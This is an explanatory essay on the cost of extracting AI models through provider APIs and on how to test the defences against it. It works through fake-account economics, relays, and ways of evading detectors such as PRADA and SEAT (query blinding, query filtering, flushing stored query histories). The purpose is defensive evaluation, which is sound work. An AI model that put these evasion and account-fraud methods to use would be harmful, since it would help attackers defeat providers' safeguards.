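Anthropic gives new API users free credit, which Qian put at $5. An attacker who buys a phone code for $0.26 therefore gains $4.74 from each new account. It makes sense to abandon each account when the credit runs out, after 208 exchanges at $0.024 each. The 16 million exchanges would take about 77,000 accounts and cost the attacker roughly $20,000 instead of $390,240.

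Faster blocking raises the attacker's costs. If the provider closed accounts after 67 exchanges, the attacker could use only $1.60 of each credit and would need 240,000 accounts, which would cost $62,400. But that is still less than a sixth of the full price of the queries. Opening extra accounts for the credit stops being worthwhile when the credit is worth less than the cheapest account, which means less than $0.26 if phone codes cost that much. A provider that wants to give away $5 should therefore first require something more expensive than a phone code.

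With a flat monthly fee, the attacker pays the whole amount in advance. A $200 plan is cheaper than paying $0.024 per exchange through the API only if the account lasts for more than about 8,300 exchanges. If the provider closes the account after 667 exchanges and doesn't refund the fee, each exchange costs $0.30, more than twelve times the API price. Quick detection is therefore especially valuable for subscriptions.

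An attacker using stolen cards pays for the cards instead of the queries. At $25 each, the low end of Mukherjee and Schmitt's old range, 24,000 cards would cost $600,000, so paying $384,000 for the queries would be cheaper. Stolen cards would save money if each one covered more than $25 of queries before the provider blocked it. That would happen with longer exchanges, slower blocking, or cards that each worked for several accounts.

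### How a relay makes accounts almost free

So far the attacker has bought every account for extraction alone. A relay's operator buys accounts to serve other customers, whose payments may already cover the cost. An operator who also extracts models can keep a copy of every exchange and pay nothing extra for the accounts.

Suppose a relay opens accounts for $5 each, and each comes with $100 of free cloud credit. Sixteen million exchanges at $0.024 use up the credit on 3,840 accounts, which cost $19,200 to open. If the relay sells the access at a tenth of the official price, its customers pay $38,400. The relay's operator keeps the 16 million exchanges and makes a profit of $19,200, before labour and other expenses. In the formula, R and F together exceed the first two terms.

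A higher account price would end that profit. At $50 per account, the relay would pay $192,000 for accounts and lose $153,600 after subtracting its customers' payments. But that loss is about one cent per exchange, less than half the official price, so an AI developer might keep the relay running just for the data.

The relay in this example collects whatever its customers ask. That may be useful for programming but less so for a specialised subject. An extractor that wants particular answers has to add its own queries to the relay's traffic, which could get the accounts banned sooner.

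Suppose a relay has 900,000 ordinary queries a month and accounts last for 5,000 queries each, so it needs 180 accounts. If it then accepts 100,000 extraction queries and the provider starts closing accounts after 1,000 queries each, the relay needs 1,000 accounts. At $5 each, the additional 820 cost $4,100, or 4.1 cents per extraction query, more than the official price of 2.4 cents. The relay could keep the extraction queries on separate accounts, but then the extractor alone would pay for those accounts and the original formula would apply again. An extractor's account price therefore falls towards zero only while the provider can't tell its queries from the relay's other traffic.

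### What else the attacker could buy

Whether the attacker goes ahead depends on how much the answers are worth. Let V be the most the attacker would pay for them, which can't be more than the cost of getting an equally good result another way. Extraction is worthwhile as long as Q(a/q + p) is less than V, or

a < q(V/Q − p).

If the 16 million answers are worth $10 million, the attacker can afford up to about $400 per account, so a $200 document won't stop the campaign. If the provider blocks accounts ten times sooner, the limit falls to $40 and the document check is enough. If the answers are worth only $2 million, the limit is $67 even without faster blocking. The result therefore depends as much on V, the value of the answers, as on any price in the formula, but outsiders can only guess at V.

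For image classifiers, collecting and labelling training data is often a cheap alternative to extraction. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares the two costs, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, as an example. Amazon's labelling service would charge four cents per photograph, or $2,400 for the set, and anyone can collect similar photographs from the web for practically nothing.

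One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier uses artificial images and needs 20 million queries. For the attack to cost less than $2,400, each query must cost less than $0.00012. Ten-cent accounts that last for 667 queries would add $0.00015 per query, so this weak check alone would make the attack a waste of money, even if the queries themselves were free.

An attacker who uses only 3,000 real photographs can afford much more, up to 80 cents per query. But this overstates the attacker's advantage, because so few photographs produce a considerably worse model. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, a copy trained on a tenth of the original data reached 79.21% accuracy, compared with 95.54% for the original. A copy trained on half the data reached 92.09%, but at that size extraction has to cost less than eight cents per query.

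Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the original model's full probabilities, on its chosen categories alone, and on the true labels, and the results were nearly the same. An attacker who already has suitable photographs therefore gains only the labels, which Amazon sells for four cents each. They conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction, except in fields like medicine, where labels are expensive.

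That conclusion is hard to extend to today's language models. Shafran and colleagues tested classifiers, which return a single category, while a chatbot may return several pages of working. If a specialist earns $50 an hour and takes half an hour to write such an answer, a million answers cost $25 million. A million short answers from Claude would cost $24,000. Even if a strict identity check forced the attacker to buy 1,500 documents at $200 each, the total would be $324,000, still less than paying human experts.

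Open models are a more serious alternative. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, with no accounts to buy and no risk of a ban. natolambert argues that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that teams building fully open models have had trouble improving their results by switching to the strongest teachers. He thinks answers from a leading closed model are most useful when a developer moves into a new field where the American laboratories are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. Lambert works on open models himself, so he has first-hand experience but perhaps also a reason to play down how much open models owe to closed ones.

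Running an open model still takes computing power. Interconnects reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, used millions of hours of graphics-chip time to generate training data. If an hour costs $2, a million hours cost $2 million, about five times the bill for the 16 million queries in the example. Lambert also points out that Chinese developers may have money but not enough chips, and that buying answers is one of the few other ways to get more computing power. Such a developer might pay more for extraction than it would cost to run an open model if it had enough chips.

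Extraction doesn't replace the whole cost of developing a model either. Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Lambert thinks the February campaigns could have meaningfully improved the developers' models, but he doesn't consider extraction a crucial factor in the models' abilities.

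OpenAI tested how long the advantage of extracted reasoning lasts by training two versions of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One version was trained on the exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that ordinary users get. The version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computing power OpenAI tested, and it fell behind with less. The exact reasoning may therefore be less valuable to an attacker than its secrecy suggests, although OpenAI still concluded that protecting it could limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills.

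Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if extraction became impossible, some Chinese laboratories would suffer a temporary setback, the independent ones most of all, and a domestic data industry would grow to meet the demand. This is a commentator's forecast, not a measurement, but it suggests a useful way to estimate V, as the cost of being a few months late plus the price of replacement data. A few months could be worth a great deal to a laboratory that depends on its next release to raise money.

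### What the defence costs the provider

Providers don't appear to publish what their account checks cost or how many customers leave because of them, so the next table uses invented figures for a provider with a million honest customers a year. In this example, a text message costs five cents and a document check costs $1.50. The phone check makes 2% of customers give up, the document check makes 10% give up, and an ordinary customer brings in $50 of profit. The last row covers only 20,000 heavy users, who bring in $500 each.

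| Check | Cost of checking | Profit lost | Provider's total | Added to the attacker's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, for everyone | $50,000 | $1 million | $1.05 million | $6,240 |
| Document, for everyone | $1.5 million | $5 million | $6.5 million | $240,000 to $4.8 million |
| Document, for heavy users | $30,000 | $1 million | $1.03 million | The same, if basic accounts can't get the answers |

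Lost customers cost far more than the checks, so a provider should measure how many people abandon each step before it negotiates the price of text messages. The phone check looks like very poor value, but it also reduces spam and payment fraud, and it applies to every attacker at once. The document check can be worth its cost even when it adds less to the attacker's bill than the provider pays, but only if it makes the attacker give up rather than pay.

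Wrongly blocking a thousand customers, at $50 of profit each, would add $50,000 to the total. Most of the risk comes from large customers, since one business that brings in $100,000 a year is worth as much as 2,000 ordinary customers. A provider can afford to have someone call such a business before closing its account.

A provider that blocks extraction also gives up revenue. The attacker in the worked campaign would have paid $384,000. The Tribune reports that Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens from malicious networks. At Opus 5.5 prices, a trillion tokens split equally between input and output would bring in $12 million, but a trillion tokens of stored input would bring in only $200,000. In either case, the provider would lose less than the official price, because it saves the computing power needed to answer and would have had to refund some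 payments made with stolen cards.

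## Testing the defence against an attacker who adapts

A provider whose checks drive away honest customers needs to know how much those checks raise an attacker's costs. The detection rate on known attacks is a poor guide, because the provider must choose its checks and detector first, and the attacker can then see which accounts survive and use the cheapest method that works. If a detector catches 99% of one kind of attack and 10% of another, attackers will use the second kind.

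Juuti and colleagues found that PRADA caught every extraction attack known in 2018. A year later, Chen and colleagues noted that an attacker could restore the bell curve PRADA looks for by inserting dummy queries. Dummy queries cost money, so PRADA might still make extraction more expensive, but its perfect detection rate doesn't measure how much more.

### The cost multiplier as a measure

The cost multiplier answers the question directly. Write C₁(s) for what strategy s costs the attacker with the defence, and C₀(s) for what it costs without. Then

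M = min C₁(s) / min C₀(s),

where each minimum covers every strategy that produces a copy of the required quality.

The cheapest strategy without the defence can differ from the cheapest strategy with it. Suppose strategy A costs $1,000 on an undefended service and strategy B costs $1,500. The defence raises the cost of A to $20,000 but the cost of B only to $1,800. Someone who tested A alone would report a multiplier of 20. The true multiplier is 1.8, because the attacker would switch to B.

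To measure how much adapting adds to an attacker's costs, the tester has to compare attacks that produce equally accurate copies. When attackers disguised their queries from the MMD detector, the copy's accuracy fell from about 76% to 67%, so counting only the queries they sent would understate the cost of the disguise. The tester has to find out how many more queries would restore the accuracy, and include their price.

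The false positive rate has to stay fixed too, or the provider could make any detector look stronger by lowering its threshold. The rate is most useful when measured per account over a stated period, such as 0.1% of honest accounts a month, because an honest customer who is wrongly flagged loses the whole account rather than a single query.

No test can find the true minimum cost, because nobody can try every strategy. If testers obtain a good enough copy for $5,000, an attacker needs at most $5,000 and may need much less. Zhao and colleagues consider current frameworks insufficient for quantifying how extractable a model is under different constraints, so theory doesn't supply a lower limit either. A test therefore gives an upper limit on the strength of a defence, provided that the cost without the defence is estimated correctly. If testers overlook a cheap way to copy the undefended model,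 they will divide by too large a number and the multiplier will be too low.

### Attacking a detector with query blinding

Chen and colleagues attacked their own 2019 detector and counted the accounts that each attack used up. They had built it to catch people searching for adversarial examples, but their testing method applies equally well to extraction.

The detector uses a similarity encoder, a neural network that converts each image into 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to images that look alike. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar images among the account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account.

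Two existing attacks succeeded every time but needed many accounts. One took 14,720 queries and 288 accounts on average, and the other took 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. In both cases the detector closed an account about every 51 queries, which is as early as it can act because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

Chen and colleagues then developed query blinding. The attacker sends altered versions of the inputs they care about, which look less alike but still reveal the answers the attacker wants. The researchers tried simple alterations, and also trained another neural network to produce better ones. They compared the full detector with a simpler one that measured differences between pixels:

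| Disguise | Attacks that succeeded | Accounts needed, with the encoder | Accounts needed, comparing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and mild | 55% | 264 | 263 |
| Simple and strong | 43% | 481 | 60 |
| Learned by a neural network | 76% | 97 | 12 |

Against the mild disguise, the encoder was no better than comparing pixels, so testing only that disguise would have suggested that the encoder was a waste of effort. Against the learned disguise, the two detectors differed eightfold. The learned disguise also reduced the number of accounts the attacker needed to a third of the 288 required by the cheaper of the original attacks.

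The figure of 97 may not hold for a real service. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about one ordinary query in 1,000. The attack with the learned disguise triggered it once every 138 queries, so over the same number of queries, an honest customer would lose about one account for every seven the attacker lost. The researchers acknowledged that a lower false positive rate might be necessary in practice. The provider would then have to relax the threshold, and the attacker could keep each account for longer.

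The account counts appear to cover only successful attacks. If a failed attack uses as many accounts as a successful one, an attacker who succeeds 76% of the time needs about 128 accounts per success.

The defence also depends on keeping the encoder secret. An attacker could learn about it by opening accounts and noting which queries got them closed. Chen and colleagues expected this to take thousands of accounts, so they thought it unlikely to work. But at $0.26 for an American phone code, verifying 5,000 accounts would cost $1,300, and the attacker could reuse the knowledge.

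Newer evasion attacks can succeed against this detector with as few as two or three accounts, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). The original test included the best attacks its designers could find, but attacks that need fewer accounts appeared later.

### SEAT

Chen and colleagues suggested training their encoder to resist disguises and applying their detection method to model extraction. Zhang, Chen and Wagner did both in 2021 with SEAT (similarity encoder by adversarial training). Wagner had also worked on the earlier detector. In adversarial training, a procedure repeatedly searches for altered examples that fool the network, and the network learns from those examples. A similarity encoder trained this way learns to give a picture and its disguised version similar numbers.

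张 (2023), in *深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法*, a set of lecture slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains how SEAT works:

1. The provider trains the encoder on the images it used to train the model it wants to protect.
2. It encodes every query an account sends and stores the result.
3. When a new query arrives, SEAT finds the most similar earlier one. If the two are closer than a threshold, it counts them as a pair.
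4. When an account has too many pairs, the provider closes it, and the attacker has to continue from a new one.

SEAT is aimed at attackers who have a few genuine images and generate many variations of them. The evaluation recorded the number of accounts these attackers needed and the accuracy of the finished copy, both of which are needed to calculate a cost multiplier. According to 张, the attackers lost at least 29 accounts, whichever set of images they started from. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports a maximum of 65 accounts for one copied model.

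Zhang, Chen and Wagner also tested two adaptive attacks, query filtering and query blinding. In query filtering, the attacker builds an imitation of SEAT's encoder and uses it to discard queries that look too similar to earlier ones. The researchers report that SEAT performed well against both attacks, and attribute this to the encoder and its randomness.

PRADA closed more accounts than SEAT against ordinary attacks, but SEAT did better against the adaptive attacks. A provider that compared the two only on ordinary attacks would have chosen PRADA, even though it was easier for an adaptive attacker to evade.

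张 points out that an attacker can still bypass SEAT by using photographs from a public dataset, because those photographs aren't variations of one another. If the photographs can train a copy of the same quality, the attacker may need only one account, and the multiplier for the whole defence is close to 1 however well SEAT catches generated images. In the later comparison with the MMD detector, SEAT did hardly better than chance on text.

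Honest customers also face some risk of being mistaken for attackers. Zhang reports an error rate below 0.05% for honest users, but SEAT's count of similar pairs only goes up, so the risk grows as a customer sends more queries. If one honest query in 1,000 happens to resemble an earlier one and the limit is 50 pairs, a customer reaches the limit after about 50,000 queries, which a short test would not reveal.

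### From accounts to money

Calculating the cost of fake accounts requires a price per account as well as a count. Chen and colleagues didn't estimate a price, and the counts for SEAT don't include one either.

Suppose an attack on an undefended service costs $20 in queries and needs one free account, and a detector forces the attacker to use 65. The cost multiplier then depends almost entirely on the price of an account:

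| Account price | Cost of 65 accounts | Total with $20 of queries | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, a British phone code | $6.50 | $26.50 | 1.3 |
| $0.26, an American phone code | $16.90 | $36.90 | 1.8 |
| $200, a forged document | $13,000 | $13,020 | 651 |

A 65-fold increase in accounts can therefore raise the attacker's costs by a third or multiply them by hundreds. A paper about a detector can reasonably leave the price of an account unspecified, because it varies between providers, but a provider needs its own figure to judge whether the detector is useful.

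Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of a different response, in which the attacker keeps a single account and avoids triggering the detector. Suppose the provider stores each account's last 10,000 queries. An attacker who knew exactly when the next query would trigger an alarm could first send 10,000 random queries to push out the old ones. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at the $1.50 per 1,000 that Google then charged for image recognition, compared with about $20 without the defence.

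The attacker could avoid this 75-fold increase by buying 97 accounts. At $0.26 each, they cost about $25 and bring the total to $45, a little over twice the original cost. The random queries are cheaper only if an account costs more than about $15. Raising the price beyond that would have no effect on an attacker with this knowledge. To increase the attacker's costs further, a provider would have to store more queries, so that pushing them out of the record took longer.

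### A test procedure

These examples suggest a procedure for testing account checks and detection together:

1. Choose the quality the copy must reach, and measure it on questions the attacker never sent.
2. Find the lowest cost of such a copy with the defence switched off.
3. Set the detector's threshold using complete histories of accounts that the provider knows to be honest.
4. Tell the testers how the defence works, and let them change their method after every ban.
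5. For each method, train a new copy, check its quality, and recalculate the total cost, including labour and delay.
6. Keep the lowest total, and continue until more effort stops lowering it.

Training a new copy each time is expensive, but skipping it can give the wrong answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give watermarks as an example in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* An attacker can paraphrase the model's answers to remove a watermark, but the paraphrase may also remove what made the answers useful for training, or leave enough of the watermark to identify the copy. Testing the paraphrased text can't distinguish these outcomes, so Liu and colleagues train a copy on it and test the copy. Disguised queries need the same test, because they may escape the detector but produce answers that are of little use for training.

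The testers should know everything about the defence except details that the provider can replace quickly, such as a random key. Attackers can learn which signals the provider uses from former employees, vendors and thousands of closed accounts. If a defence relies on its design staying secret, the provider should find out how much protection would remain once attackers knew the design.

The testers then vary which queries the attacker sends, how fast and from how many accounts, how much ordinary traffic it mixes in, which verification resource it uses, and which route it takes to the model. The next table shows an invented example in which a small team needs 100,000 answers at $0.024 each, or $2,400 without the defence. The provider requires an identity document for each account and closes accounts after an average of 667 answers. Each forged document costs $200.

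| What the attacker changes | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of queries | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | $30,000 | $2,400 | $32,400 | 13.5 |
| Queries: less conspicuous, but 50% more of them; accounts last for 3,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $3,600 | $13,600 | 5.7 |
| Cover traffic: three ordinary queries for each useful one; accounts last for 2,000 useful answers | 50 | $10,000 | $9,600 | $19,600 | 8.2 |
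| Pace: 100 answers per account per day, with no bans | 20 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| Resource: people who pass the check for $10 | 150 | $1,500 | $2,400 | $3,900 | 1.6 |
| Route: a cloud platform where an account costs $2 | 150 | $300 | $2,400 | $2,700 | 1.1 |

A test with a known attack would give the result in the first row. But the attacker can go through the cloud platform, so the defence is worth 1.1 or less.

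Testing one change at a time can still overestimate the defence. If the attacker uses the cloud platform and also slows down, they need only 20 accounts at $2 each, and the total falls to $2,440, only 2% more than an undefended attack. The campaign then takes 50 days. If each day costs the attacker $100, the delay adds $5,000, and the faster campaign through the cloud platform is cheaper again. The test therefore needs an attacker profile with a deadline, and a provider worried about several kinds of attacker will need a multiplier for each.

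The provider can also use the table to decide what to improve. Suppose it makes its detector twice as fast, so that ordinary extraction accounts last for 333 answers instead of 667. The attacker on the cloud platform then needs about 300 accounts, and the multiplier rises only from 1.13 to 1.25. Suppose instead that the provider extends the document check to the cloud platform, and a repeated selfie check stops people from lending their identities. The cheapest remaining method in the table would then be the slow one, with a multiplier of 2.7. The provider would have good reason to look for accounts that work together, since that coordination is the usual weakness of a slow campaign.

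The provider can do most of this testing on its own systems. It can replay the query histories of honest users, mix in its own extraction queries, and estimate the attacker's costs from market prices for cards and documents without buying any. It needs to test the detector as it operates in practice, including the human reviewers, because if a flagged account waits three days for a decision, the attacker gets three more days of answers.

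### What to report

A single multiplier hides most of what a reader needs in order to judge it. The report on a test should include:

- the quality of the copy, how the team measured it, and how much training data the attacker already had
- what the testers knew about the defence
- every strategy they tried, including the failures, and how long they spent looking
- the source and date of each account price, and the sharing limit
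- how many answers each account gave, not just the average
- the false positive rate per honest account, the period it covers, and how many customers gave up at sign-up
- who carried out the test and who paid for it

Dziedzic and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the attacker's copy against the amount of information the attacker's queries had revealed, and compared attackers with legitimate users. A provider testing account checks can plot the lowest cost it has found for making a copy against the copy's quality, which is more useful than a single figure. A defence might multiply the cost of an excellent copy by five but leave a mediocre one almost as cheap as before, which would matter if mediocre copies were good enough to sell.

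Another useful curve shows the lowest known cost over the course of testing. If it fell from $30,000 to $4,000 in the first week and stayed there for the next two months, the result is fairly credible. If it was still falling on the last day, the team hasn't yet learned how strong the defence is.

A small test gives a very uncertain estimate of how many answers an account yields before it closes. If each query has the same small chance of triggering a ban, the standard deviation of account lifetimes is about equal to their mean. The standard error of the mean is then about 32% of the mean with 10 accounts and 10% with 100. The number of queries an attacker needs also varies. Chen and colleagues reported 13,400, plus or minus 8,400, for their best disguised attack.

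Showing that a detector has a very low false positive rate requires a large sample. If it flags none of n honest accounts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A provider that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% would have to test about 3,000 honest accounts without flagging any.

The sample of honest customers should include unusual ones, since a detector is most likely to block them. An average over all customers would hide a group that the detector blocks constantly. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are legitimately almost identical. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) more broadly criticises detectors that compare each query with individual earlier ones, because ordinary queries can be unexpectedly similar and an adaptive attacker can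 adjust the differences to stay outside the threshold.

### Results that mislead

Some tests give the attacker only one account at a time. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the provider stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker who stopped before each alarm and waited for the record to clear would need more than a year to finish the attack. But an attacker with ten accounts could use one while the records of the others cleared, and finish in about 40 days. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that compares each query with fingerprints of all users' past queries, so attackers gain much less by switching accounts.

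Counts of accounts used one after another, like those for SEAT, can mislead in the same way. Suppose 6,400 of an attacker's queries each resemble one earlier query, and the provider closes an account after 100 such pairs. An attacker who uses each account until it closes needs about 64 accounts. If the attacker instead spreads the queries randomly over ten accounts from the start, both queries land in the same account for only about 640 of the pairs. Each account then has about 64 pairs, so the provider closes none of them.

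List prices for accounts can be too low, because some phone codes fail, or too high, because some numbers support several accounts. If the provider can't find the price of a finished account on its own service, it should calculate the multiplier with both a low and a high price, and give more weight to the low one.

Test results also go out of date. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* says Blacklight cut the success rate of the best evasion attacks to as low as 0%, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that some attacks can now bypass it.

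A test that includes "adaptive attacks" may still not test the part of the defence that matters for accounts. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers six extraction attacks on language models, ten defences and two adaptive attacks. Three of the defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, examine queries. The adaptive attacks paraphrase the model's answers, or translate them into French and back, after the attacker has collected them. This is a sensible test of watermarks, but it leaves the queries unchanged, so it can't show how well the three query detectors would work against an attacker trying to avoid them.

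The six attacks are also less varied for a query detector than they seem, because four of them draw their queries from the same pool and differ only in how they train the copy. Most of the comparisons use 1,000 queries, fewer than the average account sent in Alibaba's campaign. The benchmark is useful for comparing ways of training a copy, as its designers intended, but a provider couldn't use it to calculate how many accounts an attacker would need.

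After introducing a defence, a provider may observe less extraction partly because attackers have become harder to detect. Suppose attackers collect 100 million answers a month and the provider recognises 90 million of them. After the provider introduces a new defence, the attackers change their methods and collect 90 million, of which the provider recognises 9 million. Observed extraction has fallen by 90%, but actual extraction has fallen by only 10%. Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99% in the reasoning that distillers obtained may well reflect a real improvement, but it doesn't rule out a similar drop in detection.

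A provider can estimate what share of extraction campaigns it detects by running some of its own without telling the people who operate the detector. If they find 6 out of 20, the provider probably recognises about 30% of similar campaigns, and the real total could be around three times what it observes. That total would be too low if real attackers were better at hiding than the test team. It also wouldn't include attackers who had moved to another company's model, which may be a success for the provider but doesn't reduce extraction overall.

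Most results so far come from researchers testing detectors they designed and companies measuring the effect of their own safeguards, and both have an interest in the outcome. Their results still have some value because they have the best access to the data, but an outside team would have less reason to stop looking for weaknesses once the results were good. That team would need realistic account histories for honest users, permission to open accounts through every route, and enough time to change its methods after being caught. The provider could then publish the multiplier, the assumptions and the harm to honest users, while keeping the details of the cheapest attack private until it had dealt with it.
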